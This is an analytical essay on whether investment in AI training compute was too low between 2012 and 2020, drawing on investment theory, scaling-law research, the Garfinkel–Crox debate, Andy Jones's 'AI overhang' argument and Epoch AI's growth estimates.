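Dividing by *K* assumes that a large organization absorbs new equipment more easily than a small one. Several models that Abel and Eberly cite make a similar assumption. Without this assumption, the best policy would be to add the same number of machines every year, and growth would be linear.

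Whether this laboratory underinvests depends on how we define the warranted level. If we count adjustment costs, the gap is 1 in every year. The gap is very large at first if we instead define the warranted level as the number of machines the laboratory would want without those costs. The first definition is better for judging investors, because they had to pay those costs.

But adjustment costs don't justify starting from such a low level. If the laboratory had begun tripling three years earlier, it would have 27 times as many machines at any given date, and the main ingredients of AlexNet existed several years before 2012. Google is also a poor match for a laboratory with ten machines, because it already had large data centers and people who knew how to run them. On OpenAI's chart, the compute used in the largest training run grew more than a hundredfold a year between December 2015 and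 October 2017. This suggests that adjustment costs were not very steep for Google, at least for programs that learn by playing games against themselves.

### What waiting is worth

Uncertainty gives companies another good reason to delay investing. Suppose a $10 million computer cluster will turn out to be worth either $30 million or nothing, with equal chances, and the company will learn which in a year. If it builds now, its expected profit is $5 million. If it waits and builds only if the cluster proves valuable, it has an even chance of making $20 million, so its expected profit is $10 million minus the cost of the delay. Waiting is therefore better if the delay costs less than $5 million.

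Dixit and Pindyck (1994) wrote the first detailed book on this way of thinking. It treats an opportunity to invest as an option, which can be worth a lot and which a company gives up when it commits the money. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) found that under reasonable assumptions, a company should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

*Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (Pindyck, 1986) also applies the theory to how much capacity a firm should build. In its numerical example, a firm that knows its future demand should build 1.5 units of capacity, but only 0.67 units if demand fluctuates by about 20% a year. Uncertainty makes each unit worth more, because the firm can use it if demand rises and leave it idle if demand falls, but it increases the value of the option to wait even more. With fluctuations of 40%,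 demand must be more than three times as high before the firm should build anything.

In this example, 20% fluctuations cut the best capacity by a little more than half. The value of waiting can justify building nothing, or building very little when a project is barely worth starting, but it is a much weaker reason to spend a thousandth of the right amount on a clearly worthwhile one.

These models make sudden steps look less suspicious. In Pindyck's model, a sensible firm invests in spurts, when demand rises above its previous peak. Abel and Eberly add fixed costs that a firm pays whenever it invests, so the firm does best to invest nothing while the value of new capital stays within a certain range. If the value rises above that range, investment jumps from zero to a substantial amount. A company could therefore have gone from tiny training runs to very large ones without having made a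 mistake earlier.

Two features of AI before 2018 weaken the case for waiting. First, Pindyck assumes that the equipment has little value in any other use, but a company could move its chips to other work, and Google rented some of its own out by the hour. Second, waiting helps only if the company can learn something without investing, and the best way to find out what a very large language model could do was to train one. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* similarly argues that if regulators learn about AI's harms by watching people use it, faster adoption is generally better, especially if society can reverse that adoption.

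A company could also wait for a competitor to run the experiment and publish the result. Waiting might be the most profitable choice for each company, but if they all wait, nobody runs the experiment.

Economists have tried to calculate the best level of AI investment while accounting for some of these obstacles. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of automation with adjustment costs for both computing and other capital, and with optional settings for investor uncertainty and for benefits that spill over to others. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's best investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centers. Including spillovers barely changes the result, but adding an even chance that AI can never automate more than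 30% of tasks lowers the best investment to about 15% of world output.

The $25 trillion figure is not a serious estimate of what investors should have spent. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's growth forecasts far too aggressive, and they suggest several reasons why investors might reasonably spend less, such as future regulation and the unknown cost of automating physical work. The model also describes 2025, when investors had already seen GPT-4. An investor in 2015 was unsure about much more than whether AI could automate 30% of tasks or all of them. The calculation is more useful for judging how much uncertainty should reduce investment. In this model, fairly severe uncertainty lowers the best level of investment by about a third, which is far too little to explain a thousandfold gap.

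### Three meanings of "neglected"

People who say AI was neglected before 2020 may mean that companies spent less than would have maximized their profits, that they spent less than would have been best for society, or simply that they spent little.

Growth is most informative about profit. A company that multiplies its spending ninefold a year is clearly looking for worthwhile investments, and we would expect it to reduce any gap it knows about. Large gaps should also be hard to sustain. If every doubling of spending adds the same profit, a thousandfold gap means that the next dollar brings in $1,000, and anyone who recognized that opportunity would have become very rich. But the growth doesn't show that everybody recognized it, or that the gap had closed by 2018.

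For society as a whole, Jones and Williams derive a formula for the gap in research and development spending:

best spending / actual spending = rate of return on R&D / (real interest rate − growth adjustment)

The studies they review find an average return of about 28%, counting only gains within the industry that does the research. Dividing that return by a real interest rate of 7%, without the adjustment, puts the best level of research spending at four times the actual level. The adjustment can only make the denominator smaller, so four is a lower bound. Counting gains in the industries that buy the resulting products raises the estimated return to nearly 100%, which would give a ratio of about 14.

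Jones and Williams assume that research spending grows at the same rate as the economy, so spending can rise every year and still stay at a quarter of the best level indefinitely. Growth is therefore very weak evidence of whether AI investment was too low for society.

Spending can also be too high for society. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, modeled pressures toward both too little and too much research. Companies tend to underinvest because customers get part of the benefit and later researchers build on the work for free. But companies also duplicate each other's research in races, and some of the profit from a new product comes at the expense of an older one, which both push spending too high. In the model, companies nearly always do too little research, mainly because inventors capture only part of what their inventions are worth.

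AI may be an exception, because this model doesn't include harm from the technology itself. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology whose dangers become clearer over time, and find that society does best to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Their model covers using a technology rather than developing it, but it shows how investment that looks too low to someone seeking profit could be about right for everyone else.

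In effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, a "neglected" cause is often just one that receives few resources. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that how many people or dollars a problem already has matters only as a rough indication of what more money could do. The usual reasoning assumes diminishing returns. If every doubling of funding does the same amount of good, an extra dollar does a thousand times as much good for a cause that receives $1,000 as for an equally important one that receives $1 million.

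*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* explains why low spending can be a poor sign of underinvestment. If other funders are well informed and have the same goals, they will already have moved money to wherever it does the most good. A cause with no funding may then be the worst one available, and funding levels don't show which of the funded causes deserves more. Technology investors share the goal of making money, so their small spending on AI in 2012 is weak evidence that they missed something, unless we also have reason to think they were badly informed.

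We can also learn very little from the growth about whether spending was small, because a sum is small only compared with something else. *Everything is neglected* argues that a donor learns little by comparing a cause's funding with either an ideal level or the funding of other causes. But to judge past investors, we need to compare their spending with an ideal level, however hard that level is to estimate.

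### Three explanations of the growth

The rapid growth between 2012 and 2018 has three main explanations. Companies may have been catching up after neglecting AI. They may have been keeping pace with a warranted level that was itself rising quickly. Or they may have been willing to spend more, but held back by technical limits. Each would leave different traces:

| | Catching up | Rising warranted level | Technical limits |
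|---|---|---|---|
| Later slowdown | When spending reaches the warranted level | When good news about returns becomes rarer | When larger runs become harder to engineer |
| Sudden steps | When a company notices an opportunity it had missed | After results that change many investors' expectations | After a new method or chip removes a limit |
| Unused capacity | Plenty at first, little at the end | Little at any time | Chips are available, but adding them to a run achieves little |
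| Share of budgets | Rises from tiny to substantial | Rises with expected revenue | Stays small while the limit lasts |

The explanations can be true together, and the right mixture may differ between games and language, or between Google and everyone else.

The largest training runs grew more slowly after about 2018, but their cost still rose 2.4-fold a year or more and eventually reached hundreds of millions of dollars. If spending had caught up with the warranted level by 2018, that level must have more than doubled every year afterward. Catching up therefore can't fully explain the growth in spending.

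The idea that spending grew because the warranted level was rising doesn't fit the timing well. It would imply that growth slowed in 2018 because good news had become rarer, but GPT-1 and BERT both appeared that year and made language models look much more promising. Engineering problems fit the timing better, although the need for dedicated clusters did not delay GPT-3 for long.

The slowdown is also too uncertain to settle the question. Epoch AI found that the training compute of Google DeepMind's largest models grew about fivefold a year from July 2012 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. A line with a break in January 2018 fitted these models more closely than a straight line but did slightly worse on held-out data, with an average squared error of 1.42 against 1.37, so Epoch AI kept the straight line. If Google DeepMind, which was behind the largest early runs, had stopped catching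 up in 2018, we would expect a clearer change in its growth.

The jump in compute for the largest training runs from late 2015 happened almost entirely at Google and DeepMind. A rise in how much spending was justified across the whole industry is hard to square with this, because other rich companies could read the same research papers but took years to follow. The runs may have been valuable only to Google, which had designed its own chips and owned the leading Go program.

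The easing of technical limits explains this jump well. New chips and methods for spreading work over many machines arrived at about the same time, and the largest increases came in games, where those methods worked best.

They don't explain why language models started so late, since Google had already trained a translation system with far more compute than the first Transformer used. At the hardware prices used earlier, which include only wear on the chips, the final training run cost about $100 for GPT-1, about $10,000 for GPT-2 and about $1 million for GPT-3.

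A company could sensibly have spent more than $100 on a promising language model, so this growth looks like catching up. But it also fits a careful investor, who tries something cheaply, sees that it works, and then spends a hundred times as much. A bolder company might have saved a year or two by skipping a step, and would have risked at most about $1 million of chip wear. This is reasonable evidence of brief underinvestment in one part of the field.

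### Did researchers have more computing power than they needed?

In late 2018, some observers argued that computing power was already abundant, because researchers weren't bothering to save it. Their best example was DAWNBench, a Stanford contest that began in October 2017 and challenged teams to train networks as quickly and cheaply as possible. The first entry in an image classification task took ten days to train and cost $1,112. Within a year, a team from the education and research group fast.ai had done it in 18 minutes for $35, and in 30 minutes for $14.

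Part of this improvement came from using more and newer chips and from renting spare capacity at a discount. But training also became much faster on the same hardware. On eight Nvidia V100 GPUs, the time fell from 15 hours to three hours over four months. On one Google Cloud TPU, it fell from 12.5 hours to about 2.7. The winning teams mostly used known techniques, such as starting with small images and moving to larger ones, increasing the batch size partway through, and using less precise arithmetic. Even a Google team that was trying to show off the company's chips had not used all of these techniques at first.

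Researchers seemed wasteful in other ways too. Before a training run, they must choose many settings, such as how much the network changes in response to each error. They often tried every combination from a list, even though more efficient search methods existed. If computing power had been their main constraint, the argument goes, they would have adopted the more efficient methods long before a contest gave them a reason to.

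Critics had several good replies:

- Some of the speedup on the V100s came from switching to 16-bit numbers, for which the chip has special circuits. That switch alone might explain a fivefold gain. (The TPU result is better evidence, because those runs used low-precision numbers from the start.)
- Whenever hardware changes, old programs run poorly on it until engineers adapt them. Some of the early inefficiency was therefore temporary.
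- The contest used a problem that researchers had basically solved. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo's settings with an efficient search method, so the largest projects may have been less wasteful.
- Most academics expected progress to come from new ideas, not larger runs. They may have ignored ways to save compute because they didn't believe that more compute would help them.

A simpler explanation is that engineers cost more than chips. In the contest, the best methods saved about $1,100 per run. If an engineer costs $1,000 a day and needs about 20 working days to implement them, the work pays for itself only after about 18 runs, so it made more sense for a small project to let the machine run for ten days.

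This is decent evidence that a typical researcher would have gained little from a slightly larger computing budget, but much weaker evidence about very large runs. The last reply in the list also makes the waste a possible sign of underinvestment, because researchers who wrongly believed that scale wouldn't help would have both wasted computing power and underinvested in large runs. The habit of ignoring easy savings fits spending that was still catching up at least as well as it fits spending that was already at the right level. It also fits technical limits to some extent, since using many chips efficiently took engineering work that few teams had done.

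Better methods made training about five times as fast on the same hardware, but AlphaGo Zero used many thousands of times as much compute as the first Transformer. Reluctance to adopt better software can therefore explain only a small part of the difference between what companies could run and what most researchers did run.

### Small shares of large budgets

If companies were catching up after underinvesting, large training runs should have taken up a substantial share of their research budgets by the time growth slowed. AlphaGo Zero took up less than a tenth of a percent of Google's research budget, even including earlier experiments. Either Google was still spending far too little on large training runs, or it had little reason to spend more on a program that played Go.

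Training compute may understate the cost of some game-playing systems. OpenAI's Dota 2 program ran on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, which simulated the games. At Google's discounted rental prices in 2018, the CPUs cost five to ten times as much as the GPUs. Even after an adjustment of this size, the largest projects would still be a very small part of a technology company's budget.

Technical limits would explain why companies spent only small shares of their budgets on training, since even a rich company has no reason to add chips to a run if they achieve little. The idea that the amount worth spending was rising fits the years after 2020 better than the years before, because AI companies by then had growing revenue to justify their spending. Google's translation system had an obvious use in 2016, but AlphaGo Zero had no customers, so expected sales can't explain why AlphaGo Zero received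 so much more compute.

A company could justify spending $10 million on a training run if it believed the run had a 1% chance of leading to $1 billion in profit, even if it would otherwise produce nothing. In 2017, the case for a very large language model rested on good translation results and a few small experiments, so a careful manager at Google could have put the chance above or below 1%.

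## Does so much growth mean that each dollar bought little?

The growth in training compute can also be a reason to think that AI investment was not too low. Everyone could see roughly how much AI had improved between 2012 and 2018. If that improvement took far more compute than people assumed, compute was less productive than they thought, and less spending was warranted.

### Garfinkel's argument

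The researcher Ben Garfinkel made this argument in late 2018, in the AI Impacts post on OpenAI's chart, and revised it slightly in February 2019. OpenAI had presented the trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel replied that the data fit a more pessimistic interpretation at least as well. He argued that people who had underestimated the growth in compute must have overestimated how much progress a given amount of compute produced. Given cost forecasts such as Carey's, they had also overestimated how long the growth could last. He concluded that progress should slow fairly soon, and that AI would be less advanced by then than people had expected.

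Someone who assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs had followed Moore's law since AlexNet would have estimated about sevenfold growth, or 0.85 orders of magnitude. The actual growth was more than 300,000-fold, or 5.5 orders of magnitude. If compute produced all of the progress, this rough calculation implies that each tenfold increase yielded less than a sixth of the progress that person believed it did.

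But total investment in AI grew much more slowly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites figures showing that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, while investment through public offerings, mergers and acquisitions rose from $5 billion to $23 billion. The total rose about fivefold. These figures leave out research inside large companies, so they don't cover all the money behind the progress. Still, the progress looks much greater relative to the growth in this investment than relative to the growth in compute for the largest runs.

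Garfinkel's argument also concerns the return on a proportional increase, while underinvestment depends on the return on the next dollar. Training AlexNet used up about $10 worth of hardware. A run ten times as large would have used about $90 more, so it could have been worthwhile even if it improved the results very little.

### Other fields where research got more expensive

Garfinkel thought the pessimistic interpretation should be the default, because observers of other fields nearly always treat fast-rising inputs as bad news. In the pharmaceutical industry, for example, "Eroom's law" (Moore spelled backward) describes how companies have developed new drugs at a steady rate even though research spending has grown exponentially and their tools have improved.

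Research in many industries is another example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort is rising substantially while research productivity falls sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Medicine shows a similar long-run pattern, according to the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, although in some periods before 1990, constant effort produced constant or even growing improvements.

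These results depend partly on how we measure progress. Suppose a crop yields 100 units per field and a constant research effort adds 1.5 units every year. The yield grows by 1.5% in the first year, but by only 1% a year once it reaches 150. Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling productivity, while others would say that constant effort still produces constant gains, according to an essay published by the OECD.

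Falling productivity also doesn't show that anyone is spending too much. Chip companies kept hiring researchers because each new generation of chips was worth the higher cost. Jones and Williams found that the economy spent too little on research, even though its research productivity was falling by Bloom's measure. The comparison gives good reason to expect AI progress to become more expensive, but it is only weak evidence that investors in 2015 were already spending enough.

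### Was the progress worth more than it seemed?

A writer using the name Crox replied to Garfinkel in March 2019, in *On AI and Compute*, with a simple formula:

capability = compute × algorithms

Suppose capability is compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and people believe that capability is 100 and compute is 10, so the quality of the algorithms is 10. If they learn that compute is really 50, they can lower their estimate of the algorithms to 2, raise their estimate of capability to 500, or do some of each. Crox agrees with Garfinkel that lowering the estimate of the algorithms is the better default. But nobody can measure capability precisely, so there is some room to raise the estimate of capability.

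AI progress may have been easy to undervalue because its uses had not appeared yet. Crox puts AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, at about the level of a blackbird, based on the number of neurons. The comparison is very crude, but if it is even roughly right, AI could have advanced a lot without being able to do much that people would pay for.

A commenter asked whether Crox would accept Garfinkel's argument if there were a reliable measure of how far AI was from human ability. Crox said yes, provided people had already known roughly where AI stood and how fast it was improving. Another commenter objected that the effect of extra compute on capability is weak evidence of how good the current algorithms are. That is a fair criticism of the formula, but it doesn't undermine Garfinkel's point about returns, because an investor mainly needs to know what extra compute will add.

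The history of computers gives some support to the idea that progress was undervalued. Hernandez and Brown note that about 30 years passed from the start of the information technology era before more than half of American homes had a personal computer. Anyone who judged computers by their early sales would have undervalued them. But distant profits are also worth less to an investor. At an interest rate of 7%, a dollar received in 30 years is worth 13 cents today.

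### What ten times the compute does to a language model

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured the return on compute for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and used the loss to measure prediction error. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

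When developers choose the best model size for their budget, the loss follows a power law:

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

Here *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11% however large the run already is. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. The table applies the formula and adds the cost of hardware wear at the 2017 price used earlier, 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar:

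| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% | $430 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% | $4,300 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% | $43,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% | $430,000 |

The formula gives the minimum compute, and a run with practical batch sizes needs about twice as much. The first step in the table lowers the loss by 0.29 for about $3,900, and the last lowers it by 0.23 for about $390,000. The last step costs about 125 times as much per unit of loss reduction.

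Returns diminish in image recognition too. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues compared the error rates of published image classifiers with the computation they used. They found that computation grows with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error takes roughly 500 times as much, with a 95% interval of about 130 to 15,000 times. Using a second measure, based on hardware, they projected that cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times the computation and cost about $100 billion.

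That projection makes returns look very low, but it extrapolates from models that different teams built in different ways, and computation explains only 43% of the variation in their performance. It also covers only the cost of reducing error by scaling up existing methods, and there are usually other ways to reduce it.

### How the estimates have changed

Later research considerably revised the 2020 results. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most extra compute on larger models, so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model,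 Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters and four times as much text. Chinchilla performed better. Developers who followed the 2020 advice were therefore getting less performance for their money than they could have.

The newer law also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in one of Hoffmann's estimates and corrected it to:

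loss = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. With as much compute as GPT-3 used, split between parameters and tokens to minimize the loss under this formula, the loss would be about 1.99. Ten times the compute would lower it to about 1.93. This reduction is only 3% of the total loss, but about a third of the part above the floor, which is the only part better models can remove.

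Neither law is a reliable guide to much larger runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula extrapolates poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the jump in compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as descriptions of the range researchers have tested.

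### Why a small fall in error can be worth a lot

Diminishing returns in error don't necessarily mean diminishing returns in money, because customers pay for what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss may hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". For example, a translation program that gets one sentence in five wrong may save a translator no time, while one that gets one in fifty wrong could be a successful product.

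Later experiments measured the link between training compute and economic value more directly. Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks, either with help from one of 13 language models or without help. Ten times the training compute was associated with people taking 6.3% less time. In an earlier experiment with translators (Merali, 2024), ten times the compute raised earnings per minute by 16.1%.

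These are small improvements for such a large increase in compute, but one training run can serve any number of users. If 100,000 professionals each earn $60,000 a year, saving 6.3% of their time is worth about $380 million a year. The developer would keep only part of that, since competition pushes prices down and running the model costs money.

Nobody could have done these experiments before 2020, because no model was good enough to help professionals with such tasks. Even in January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said it was unclear whether the economic returns would justify the cost of much larger training runs.

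### Better algorithms

The effective input to the largest training runs grew faster than raw compute, because researchers also learned to use each operation better. Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 1/44 as many as AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. The size of this improvement depends on how long AlexNet is trained. If its training had stopped after 62 passes through the images instead of 90, with almost the same accuracy, the improvement would be 30-fold. A later estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu agrees with the 16-month figure, but its interval runs from 4 to 25 months.

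By 2018, the improvement was 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 300,000-fold growth in compute and estimated that "effective" compute had grown 7.5 million-fold since 2012. Matching the largest runs of 2018 with 2012 methods would have taken 25 times as much compute. They call this estimate more speculative than their other results and think it is probably too low, because it ignores the work that made new abilities possible.

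This strengthens Garfinkel's argument, since the same visible progress took even more input than OpenAI's chart suggests. But it also means a dollar bought far more of any given ability. Hardware price-performance also improved about fourfold over roughly the same period, so training a network as good as AlexNet became about 100 times cheaper overall. Each dollar bought little only for developers trying to beat the best existing system.

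Falling costs also made waiting more attractive. If algorithms halve the required compute every 16 months and hardware prices halve every two and a half years, the cost of matching a given result halves about every ten months, so a company that waits two years pays about a fifth as much.

For language models, small experiments may have hidden much of the return. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets. A company that tried Transformers only on a small scale would have seen just a fraction of that advantage.

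### What an investor could have known

To call the spending of 2012 to 2019 too low, we would need to show that investors could have expected a larger run to earn more than it cost. That requires at least four facts about returns:

| Fact | What people knew by the end of 2019 |
|---|---|
| How much a larger run would reduce error | A good deal about the effects of data and model size, but there was no published law for language-model compute |
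| What the lower error would be worth to users | Fairly clear for products such as translation and speech recognition, and mostly guesswork for general language models |
| How much of that value the developer could keep | Very uncertain, because laboratories published their methods and competitors could copy them |
| How much cheaper the same result would soon become | Hardware trends were well known, but Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress only in 2020 |

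The first fact was the easiest to find out. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a large study of how error falls as training data grows. It found power laws in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. Ten times the data reduced error by 15% to 55%, depending on the task. By September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* had shown how to predict error from both data and model size.

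The Baidu study used about 50 years of GPU time, which would cost roughly $230,000 to $660,000 at the hourly prices used in the GPT-3 estimates. The largest models that Kaplan and colleagues trained were only about the size of GPT-2, so a large company could probably have measured a similar law for Transformers by 2018. Nobody published one until 2020. This delay is better evidence of underinvestment than the absence of a model like GPT-3 in 2018, because the experiment was cheap and its results would have been useful whatever they were. But the law would only have predicted a larger model's loss, not whether anyone would pay for the model.

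## Could one developer have jumped far ahead of the trend?

If the largest training runs cost little compared with what companies could afford, one company could have skipped years of the trend by spending more. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, published in July 2020, the researcher Andy Jones predicted such a jump. He expected GPT-3, then two months old, to lead Google, Facebook and others to start projects 100 times as large within months. No known training run reached that size for more than three years. People disagree about whether companies missed an opportunity or had good reasons to wait.

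### Why Jones expected a jump

Jones attributed the overhang to ignorance: companies could already build a much more powerful system, but nobody had realized that it was possible.

The argument compares the cost of GPT-3 with the budgets of large technology companies. Training GPT-3 took about $5 million of computing (near the top of the range of estimates given earlier) and perhaps $10 million of labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. Jones rounded their combined spending to $100 billion. At GPT-3's price, 100 times the compute would cost $500 million, or 0.5% of that total. Jones thought companies might spend $1 billion or more, and pointed out that the self-driving car company Waymo was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that would take much longer to reach the market.

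Computing might also have been cheaper than the $5 million figure suggests. Jones calculated that a petaflop/s-day costs about $1,000 on Nvidia's V100 data-center chips, if each chip costs $10,000 and lasts a year. The same amount of computing would cost only about $25 on a $1,000 gaming card running at its full rated speed. Jones treated this as a lower limit and suspected nobody could get close to it in practice, since otherwise GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner.

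Google's research budget had been nearly as large in 2017, so most of this room for larger runs existed well before GPT-3. In Jones's view, the situation changed in 2020 because an AI system had obvious and immediate economic value for the first time. The argument is therefore a stronger criticism of companies that held back after GPT-3 than of those that held back before it.

### Obstacles other than money

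Chips were probably the most serious constraint. GPT-3 took about 500 GPU-years, so a run 100 times as large would have occupied 50,000 V100s for a year. Jones estimated that GPT-3's chips were worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centers. One company making the larger run would have needed a whole quarter's supply, and several companies trying at once could not all have gotten enough. Manufacturers could expand production, but not within months. Google was better placed than most because it designed its own chips.

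Jones was unsure how much of a problem networking would be. A run 1,000 times as large would need 500,000 chips instead of 500, and connecting that many is very different. Engineers could probably design training methods that needed less communication between chips, but testing them might also take longer than a few months.

Data looked like less of a problem. Jones assumed that the amount of training text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that.

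A more awkward problem was that Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling law to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 used. Jones's larger run would have used about 36 times that much. In the comments on the essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that the estimate was very vague and the breakdown could come anywhere between 10,000 and 1 million petaflop/s-days. GPT-4 later used about 230,000 and was much more capable than GPT-3. But in 2020, the best published evidence gave a cautious manager a reason to try a run three times as large as GPT-3's before paying for one 100 times as large.

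Jones also considered whether competition would destroy the profits. Drug companies can patent what they discover, but a company that trains a language model can't stop others from training a similar one. Jones thought there was so much human work to replace that many companies could still make money.

This may have been too optimistic. Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022) that several organizations had trained their own versions of GPT-3 and that Facebook was releasing one publicly. OpenAI's lead had lasted less than two years. A company that spent 100 times as much might have kept its lead for longer, but it would also have needed to earn back 100 times as much.

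### Did Google's laboratories simply not believe in scaling?

One reader of Jones's essay asked why Google hadn't already trained such a model, since it had capable researchers who had invented the Transformer. Gwern answered that Google had the hardware, the money and the people, but not the belief that it would work. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the fullest version of this explanation. The hypothesis is that simple neural networks become more intelligent mainly by getting larger and training on more data, without many new ideas. Gwern thought OpenAI's leading researchers believed this and Google's mostly did not, so that "the limiting factor here is less hardware than human."

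Gwern gave different reasons why Google's two main AI laboratories did not bet on scale. Google Brain wanted results it could soon use in products such as Google Translate. DeepMind expected to reproduce the brain's abilities one at a time, inventing and refining a method for each. It would pay for a very large run once a method had worked on a hard problem, as it did with Go and StarCraft. OpenAI had much less money and far fewer people, so it had little chance of beating DeepMind with the same approach and risked less by betting on scale.

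This explanation fits the record of training runs well. It accounts for why Google paid for a huge translation system and for AlphaGo Zero but left the Transformer at a small scale for over a year. It is still an informed guess, because Gwern inferred the laboratories' beliefs from their research and from what people in the field said publicly.

Google's caution before GPT-3 also looks less foolish because even Gwern, a writer very sympathetic to scaling, had doubts. To Gwern, several language models from 2019 and early 2020 had suggested that returns were starting to fall, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and, to Gwern's surprise, showed no sign of falling returns.

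### Reasons to wait

Other readers of Jones's essay thought Google might have been right not to build its own GPT-3. One reader didn't see how Google would use it, because the model would cost much more to run than Gmail's existing text prediction and might not be much more useful. Few people at Google could approve a $15 million project, and at least one of them would have to believe the market was large. Gwern replied that better representations of web pages and advertisements could be worth billions to Google. Another reader pointed out that Google Search already used BERT, so the gain would have been only the improvement over BERT.

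A second reader compared the situation with 1997, when running the algorithms of the time on vastly more hardware would have improved them, but probably not enough to make money. This reader suggested there was perhaps more than a 30% chance that Google was right for the next five years or so. Jones accepted the 30% but thought it would be absurd not to spend $1 billion on a 70% chance of being first to sell a trillion-dollar technology.

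Jones's reply is persuasive if the prize was that large and the winner could keep much of it. But the argument also depends on the chance of success, and the 30% estimate came from a reader's question, not from evidence.

Nobody knew what a larger model would be able to do, either. Gwern used the published scaling law to project that 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would reduce its loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but admitted not knowing which new abilities would come with that reduction, and knew of nobody who did. Some well-informed people expected very little. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicts that larger models will get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not.

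Waiting also saved money, though it is hard to say how much. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. At the rental price behind the $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3, that much compute would have cost about $310 million in 2020, four times GPT-4's rental cost of $78 million. The saving was much smaller if cost is measured by hardware wear. By that measure, the same compute would have cost $47 million to $74 million in 2020, compared with $40 million for GPT-4. A fourfold saving is a good reason to wait three years if nothing is lost by the delay, but a weak one if being first is worth billions.

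### What happened to the largest runs

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵. That is a 67-fold increase in 34 months, or about 4.4-fold a year. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 170 times as much as GPT-3. It was the first model in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis to exceed Jones's hundredfold increase, more than 40 months after the essay.

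The table starts from GPT-3 and shows how much compute the largest run would have used at different growth rates. Epoch AI made the projections for fourfold and fivefold growth. The other two projections use the rates Epoch AI found for notable models and for frontier models from 2010 to mid-2020.

| Growth per year | March 2023 (FLOP) | December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (notable models) | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
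| 4-fold | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9-fold (frontier models) | 7 × 10²⁵ | 27 × 10²⁵ |
| Estimate for the actual model | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini Ultra) |

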